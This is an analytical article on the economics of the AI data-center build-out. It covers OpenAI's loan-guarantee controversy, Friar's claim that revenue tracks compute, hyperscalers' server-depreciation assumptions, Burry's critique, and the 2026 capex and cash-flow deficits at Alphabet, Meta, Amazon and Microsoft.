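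| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Buyer's own money | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Interest rate | 9% | 5% |
| Yearly interest | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Buyer's loss on default | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Lender's loss on default | 2.0 | 0 |
| Taxpayers' loss on default | 0 | 4.5 |

The chips lose $6 billion of value in both cases. The guarantee lets the buyer borrow more at a lower interest rate. It also moves most of the loss to taxpayers, while shareholders keep the profit if the investment succeeds, unless the government has charged a fee or taken shares. This was the main objection at the time. Duffy, in *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*, compared the taxpayer to a parent who co-signs a lease, and noted that OpenAI was a private company valued at $500 billion.

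Friar's correction is hard to reconcile with her words on stage. The share of a purchase that a lender will finance matters to a company buying chips, and she had accepted the interviewer's summary without qualification. Her remark also went beyond what OpenAI had formally requested. In a letter nine days earlier, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had asked the White House science office to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of products such as transformers and electrical steel. Altman's denial was therefore consistent with the letter on guarantees, though OpenAI had still asked for public money for data centers through the tax credit.

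OpenAI still faced questions about the remark in the new year. A letter dated 18 November on the Senate Banking Committee's website sought assurances from the White House against a bailout. It said the guarantees Lehane requested could support commercial data centers, which stretches what he wrote. In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Altman under what circumstances OpenAI would seek a bailout, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

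### Friar's case that revenue follows computing

Friar gave a fuller answer on 18 January 2026 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writing that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute" (Friar, 2026). She measured compute by the power its data centers draw, in gigawatts. The last column below shows her revenue figures divided by her compute figures.

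| Year | Computing (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | more than 20 | about 10.5 |

The fit between OpenAI's computing and its revenue is very close, but it rests on only three data points and doesn't establish that computing causes revenue. OpenAI rents more computing when it expects more customers, so the two would rise together even if customer demand were driving both. Friar wrote that OpenAI firmly believed more computing would have brought faster growth. Microsoft's experience gives that some support. In the quarter to June 2026, it brought some capacity online earlier than planned and Azure customers quickly paid for it, though Azure sells to a much wider range of customers than OpenAI does.

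Even if Friar is right, steady revenue per gigawatt does not show that a gigawatt pays for itself. In his letter, Lehane put the cost of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project, at $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At $10.5 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, OpenAI would need nearly five years to cover that, even if it spent nothing on staff, electricity or research. Part of the cost is for buildings, which last for decades, but OpenAI has to recover the cost of the chips much sooner.

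Friar answered this kind of worry by saying that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible. That would reduce the danger considerably, but OpenAI has not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1.4 trillion it could cancel.

### How long the companies say a server lasts

Whether five years of revenue is too long to wait depends on how long the chips stay useful. All four hyperscalers have lengthened their estimates of that useful life since 2022, according to their annual reports. The table shows the effect on profit in the first year only, for equipment the company already owned. Some companies reported the effect on operating income, while others reported the fall in depreciation, which raises pretax profit by the same amount.

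| Company | Effective | Change in assumed life | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | servers from 4 to 5 years | depreciation down $3.6 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | servers and network equipment from 4 to 6 years | operating income up $3.7 billion |
| Meta | during 2022 | most servers from 4 to 5 years, in steps | depreciation down $0.9 billion |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | servers from 4 to 6 years | depreciation down $3.9 billion |
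| Amazon | January 2024 | servers from 5 to 6 years | operating income up about $3.1 billion (forecast) |
| Amazon | January 2025 | some servers and network equipment from 6 to 5 years | operating income down about $0.7 billion (forecast) |
| Meta | January 2025 | most servers and network equipment from 5 to 5.5 years | depreciation down about $2.9 billion (forecast) |

These changes visibly affected reported results. Fortune (2024) noted that an accounting change had added two percentage points to Amazon Web Services' operating margin in the third quarter of 2024. Olsavsky attributed it to the longer server life. Meta's 2025 change was worth about 4 percent of its 2024 operating income.

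In January 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers would last, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It had also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two companies use their servers. Amazon has to rent out an old server at the market price, while Meta can move one to ranking posts. Even so, the disagreement suggests that these estimates are imprecise.

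Microsoft kept depreciating its servers over six years, the figure Hood used in January 2026. That July it lengthened the period for buildings from 15 years to 25, which Hood expected to add very little to the year's operating income.

### Burry's estimate

On 10 November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, wrote on X that understating depreciation was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. By 2028, he wrote, this would overstate profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle, another large cloud company, and by 20.8 percent at Meta. His fund had recently disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

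The post did not show how it arrived at $176 billion, but the figure is plausible if the chips last half as long as the companies assume. Cutting a server's life from six years to three adds a sixth of its purchase price to each year's depreciation charge. An extra $176 billion over three years is about $59 billion a year, the amount expected from roughly $350 billion of servers. The four hyperscalers' capex exceeded $350 billion in 2025 alone, and more than half of that spending was on servers.

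Much therefore depends on how long the servers are assumed to last. Burry based his assumption on a product cycle of two to three years for Nvidia's chips. A new generation reduces what older chips can earn, but it doesn't immediately make them worthless. "Fraud" is also a poor description of estimates that the companies publish along with their effect on profit. Most of the extensions came before AI chips dominated the companies' purchases, and Microsoft's took effect five months before the release of ChatGPT. Burry's better point is that lives based on experience with ordinary servers may not suit the AI servers that have since replaced them as the main expense.

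### The replies, and the evidence since

Nvidia and its customers replied that old chips are moved to less demanding work. A company might train its best models on a new chip for two years, use the chip to answer users' questions for a few more, and then give it jobs that can wait overnight. Colette Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said on 19 November 2025 that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, though Nvidia had launched the A100 five and a half years earlier. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them to a new customer at 95 percent of the original price. Nvidia sells these chips and CoreWeave borrows against them, so both have an interest in long chip lives, but their examples are specific enough to be some evidence.

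Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being very profitable. He compared old chips to old aircraft that airlines bring out for holiday crowds. The shortage of electricity strengthens this objection. In October 2025 Hood said that Microsoft had been short of space and power for its chips, not chips. Such a shortage keeps old chips rented because customers take what they can get, but it also makes those chips expensive to keep, since a newer chip could do far more work with the same power.

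Defenders of the companies also point out that auditors review these estimates of server life every year. Auditors can check the estimates against retirement records and the company's plans, which makes inventing a figure risky. But they can't know how a chip bought in 2025 will perform in 2030, and they have only a short record for the newest AI servers. Accounting rules require a company to revise its estimate when the evidence changes, as Amazon did.

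Evidence since then suggests that AI servers stay useful for longer than Burry assumed. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. The oldest had then been in service for a little over five years. Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 servers by 44 percent in June 2025, when they were about two years old, but they still rented for more than half the earlier price. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving servers with the newer H200 by about 15 percent. Resale prices are less informative, because hyperscalers rarely sell AI servers that they can still rent out or use themselves.

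Rising component prices probably also made old chips more worth keeping, because replacements became more expensive. Hood warned in January 2026 that higher memory prices would raise capex immediately but affect Microsoft's cloud margins only gradually, as the servers depreciated over six years. All of this evidence comes from a period of shortage. The much larger number of chips that the hyperscalers bought in 2025 will not be four years old until 2029, when they will be competing with all the chips the industry has installed since.

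## 2026: spending exceeds cash flow at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all raised their capex forecasts again in 2026, and by autumn each was spending more cash than its business brought in. The table gives the forecasts for calendar 2026 in billions of dollars. The Amazon figures come from Jassy rather than Olsavsky.

| Company | January or February | April | July | October | On 2027 |
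|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | no annual figure | about 190 | about 175, after a lease change | about 170 | fiscal 2027 above fiscal 2026 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 180 to 190 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 | a significant rise |
| Amazon | about 200 | about 200 | about 220 | about 220 | a significant rise |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 125 to 145 | 130 to 145 | 135 to 145 | no forecast yet |

The first forecasts for 2026 were more accurate than those for 2025, when Alphabet and Amazon each spent about 22 percent more than planned. The forecasts rose by 10 to 12 percent during 2026, measured from the middle of each range. Some of the money bought no extra capacity because component prices had risen. On the April call, Hood attributed about $25 billion of that year's $190 billion to these higher prices (Microsoft, 2026).

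Press reports often put Alphabet's 2027 spending at $300 billion. Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) gives that figure and 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026) gives "over $300 billion", but neither traces it to anything Alphabet published. Ashkenazi has said only that spending will rise significantly, first on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and in October she put off further detail until the fourth-quarter results. The number may be an analysts' estimate. S&P Global's Melissa Otto, quoted in Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), expected capex across the technology industry to grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Growth at that rate would take Alphabet to about $300 billion.

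### Microsoft's three figures for one year

Hood's $190 billion figure was for calendar 2026, which covers half of fiscal 2026 and half of fiscal 2027. Reports that call it a fiscal 2027 figure are wrong. For fiscal 2027, she has said only that capex will grow.

In July she lowered the figure to about $175 billion without changing Microsoft's plans. That month, Microsoft began assuming longer lives for its buildings, which moved some future leases out of capex, but it still intends to rent the same buildings.

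The October figure of about $170 billion did reflect lower spending. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported capex of $45.2 billion for July to September, below Hood's forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood said some capacity from outside suppliers was arriving late. Capex for the first three quarters of 2026 totals $118.1 billion, which leaves about $52 billion for the fourth quarter, in line with her forecast of more than $50 billion.

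The October forecast would be about $185 billion by the definition used in April. Microsoft has cut its plans for the year by about $5 billion, much less than the $20 billion drop in the headline figures. In April Karl Keirstead of UBS asked whether Microsoft could get enough components to spend about $120 billion in the second half of the year. Hood said she felt "quite good" about it. Microsoft is now heading for about $112 billion for that period by the April definition.

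Hood also forecast, in July and again in October, that free cash flow would stay positive in fiscal 2027. The lease change doesn't make that forecast easier to meet, because rent on operating leases counts against free cash flow. But Microsoft had $67 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2026, so the figure could fall a lot and still be positive.

### How Alphabet, Meta and Amazon cover the gap

Alphabet generated $42.3 billion of cash from operations between July and September and paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment. Its free cash flow was therefore negative $9.1 billion, compared with negative $5.9 billion the quarter before. Rijo (2026) noted in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that free cash flow over twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

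The company had prepared for this in June by raising $84.8 billion from a share sale, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, far more than it needed to cover one quarter's shortfall, and it bought back no stock.

Capex caused only part of the shortfall. Alphabet's operating income rose 30 percent, but its operating cash flow fell 13 percent because unpaid customer bills, taxes, inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion. A year earlier, such items had added $3.8 billion. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Some of the swing may reverse, but Alphabet may need to hold more inventory as it sells more complete systems of its own AI chips, called TPUs. Those sales are probably why inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months.

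Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion in the last quarter to reach even the low end of its 2026 capex forecast. Operating cash flow would have to rise by about half to cover that. Alphabet's profit hardly reflects the spending yet, because depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of capex.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading, although Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. The independent analyst Luke Lango wrote that investors were punishing Alphabet over how it would pay for the build-out, not over weak demand. Investors were also worried that growth in search advertising, which had paid for the spending until then, had slowed to 12 percent from 17 percent the quarter before.

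Meta's shortfall was smaller. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) gives operating cash flow of $32.8 billion and capex of $34.9 billion for the third quarter. Meta also had about $82 billion of cash and securities, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026), so it could cover a quarterly deficit of $2.1 billion for years.

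Meta's future commitments are a bigger concern. They reached about $825 billion in October, up from about $700 billion in July, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). They include $355.7 billion for data center and energy facility leases that have not yet begun, and $454.5 billion of purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel on its own. About $121 billion falls due in 2027. Meta's operations generated $97 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, so the 2027 payments are close to a full year of operating cash flow, although some of them are running costs that Meta deducts when calculating that cash flow.

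These commitments weaken Li's argument in 2024 and 2025 that building early gave Meta a cheap option to expand. An option is valuable because its holder can decline to use it, but Meta has to pay for most of this capacity whether or not it uses it. Meta can still choose how to use the capacity and try to sublet what it doesn't need.

Meta also expects to need outside money. According to its October proxy filing, management presented the board in May with three scenarios under which the company would raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, beginning as early as autumn 2026. The board has approved a class of non-voting shares that takes effect in January 2027. Meta says it may also use debt and partnerships.

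Amazon had the largest deficit over twelve months, with free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, put its third-quarter capex at $75.9 billion and quoted Jassy as saying that Amazon could afford the plan. Amazon's results partly support him. AWS revenue grew 39 percent, about twice the rate of a year before, and Amazon reported that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Olsavsky had promised this kind of growth without saying when it would come. But Amazon's total capex in 2025 about equaled AWS's revenue, and the $220 billion planned for 2026 is well above AWS's annualized revenue of $184 billion.

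### Evidence on returns

In February Ashkenazi told analysts that most of the year's capex would go to computing for Google DeepMind and cloud customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On the July call, Alphabet's managers said they were increasingly optimistic about return on invested capital (profit as a share of the money put into the business), according to Statementdog's summary, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. They also said that frontier AI research gets computing capacity before Search, YouTube and Cloud. Cloud customers therefore wait partly because Alphabet gives its own researchers priority. Nobody outside the company can measure what that research will earn.

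The return on cloud spending is easier to check. Google Cloud had operating income of about $11.1 billion in the third quarter, or 36.2 percent of its $30.7 billion in revenue. A year earlier, its operating income was about $3.6 billion. The increase comes to an annual rate of $30 billion, compared with Alphabet's total capex of $160 billion over the same twelve months. That is a good early result, given that some of the capex went to research and some to data centers that have not opened. But it somewhat overstates the return on data centers, because TPU systems contributed meaningfully to the growth, and Alphabet can sell those without building a data center to house them.

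Hood faced a blunter version of the question in April, when Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked "who's paying for all this", given that his surveys showed no increase in companies' overall technology budgets. Hood replied that Microsoft would charge for the work AI agents do as well as for each employee's license, and that customers would keep paying if the agents added value. Nadella said the money would come from lower costs or higher revenue at the customer. Neither could point to budgets that had already grown, but Microsoft's AI business had reached annualized revenue of $37 billion, up 123 percent in a year. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot rose from 20 million in April to 30 million in July.

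On the same call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein said that investors were nervous because capex was growing so much faster than revenue. Hood told him to compare revenue with spending on chips only, since about a third of capex went to buildings and leases that last 15 years or more. That is a fair point about timing, but Microsoft still has to earn back the cost of the buildings.

### Hood on overcapacity

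Hood's answer to Moerdler in July was essentially that Microsoft commits its money late, so it could slow its chip orders and delay construction. She added that it can finish a building and fill it with chips in stages, and that its own applications can use chips that customers don't rent. Nadella brought up 1873, when a boom in American railroad building ended in a financial panic. He expected ups and downs but was confident about the long-term shift to AI.

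None of this would recover what Microsoft has already spent. Its capex in the first half of 2026 was $72.9 billion, and about two thirds of that, $49 billion, went to short-lived assets. Depreciation on those assets is about $8 billion a year if spread over six years. Signed leases are just as hard to undo, and since July more of them fall outside the capex figure that Hood said she could slow. Moving idle chips to Copilot would help only if Copilot's customers then paid for more.

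Her answer also covers only one company, and Moerdler was worried about the whole industry. If all four hyperscalers cut their orders at the same time, they would save cash, but chipmakers, builders and smaller cloud companies would lose business. CoreWeave, one of those cloud companies, had $35.6 billion of scheduled debt repayments at the end of June.

### Is computing still scarce?

Hood's first defense of the spending was that there was no glut. In April she expected the shortage to last at least through 2026, and in October she said demand still exceeded supply. Azure's results support her claim. Its growth rose from 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 43 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third, above her third-quarter forecast of about 45 percent. Microsoft could hardly have beaten that forecast if its new servers were idle.

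In July Hood also cited spot prices, which customers pay to rent computing without a long contract, as a sign of scarcity. In December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. By Hood's own measure, falling rates suggest that computing is less scarce, though the rent for a given chip tends to fall when a better one appears. Unsold servers are harder to explain that way. The reports came after the hyperscalers' October earnings calls, so their CFOs' next results, in early 2027, will be a better test of scarcity than anything they have said so far.

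Microsoft's backlog is weaker evidence of broad demand than its revenue is. In the year to June, the backlog grew 84 percent, from about $368 billion, an increase of about $310 billion. Without OpenAI it grew 25 percent, so all other customers can have added at most $92 billion. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least 70 percent of the increase.

Other AI developers are making similar promises. Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing, Herrera reported. Amazon's cloud backlog reached $578 billion in October, and the agreements it had signed since its July results included ones with OpenAI and Meta. Some of the demand hyperscalers report therefore comes from other hyperscalers' AI spending.

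### OpenAI's plans and results

In February OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, which looked like a retreat from the $1.4 trillion over eight years it had announced the previous autumn. In a July presentation to investors, it raised the figure to $856 billion. If that plan also runs to 2030, it averages about $171 billion a year, almost the same as the $175 billion a year under the original commitments.

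OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026. Its annualized revenue was near $50 billion at the end of November, more than double its level at the end of 2025 but roughly unchanged from two months earlier. Friar had argued in January that revenue follows computing. Two flat months are too few to refute her, but if revenue stayed flat while OpenAI added capacity, that would seriously weaken her argument.

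In November, Friar said OpenAI would continue to build. She has less freedom to change course than Hood does. Microsoft can stop ordering chips and live on the cash from its other businesses, while OpenAI must meet its compute commitments and depends on investors to cover its losses.
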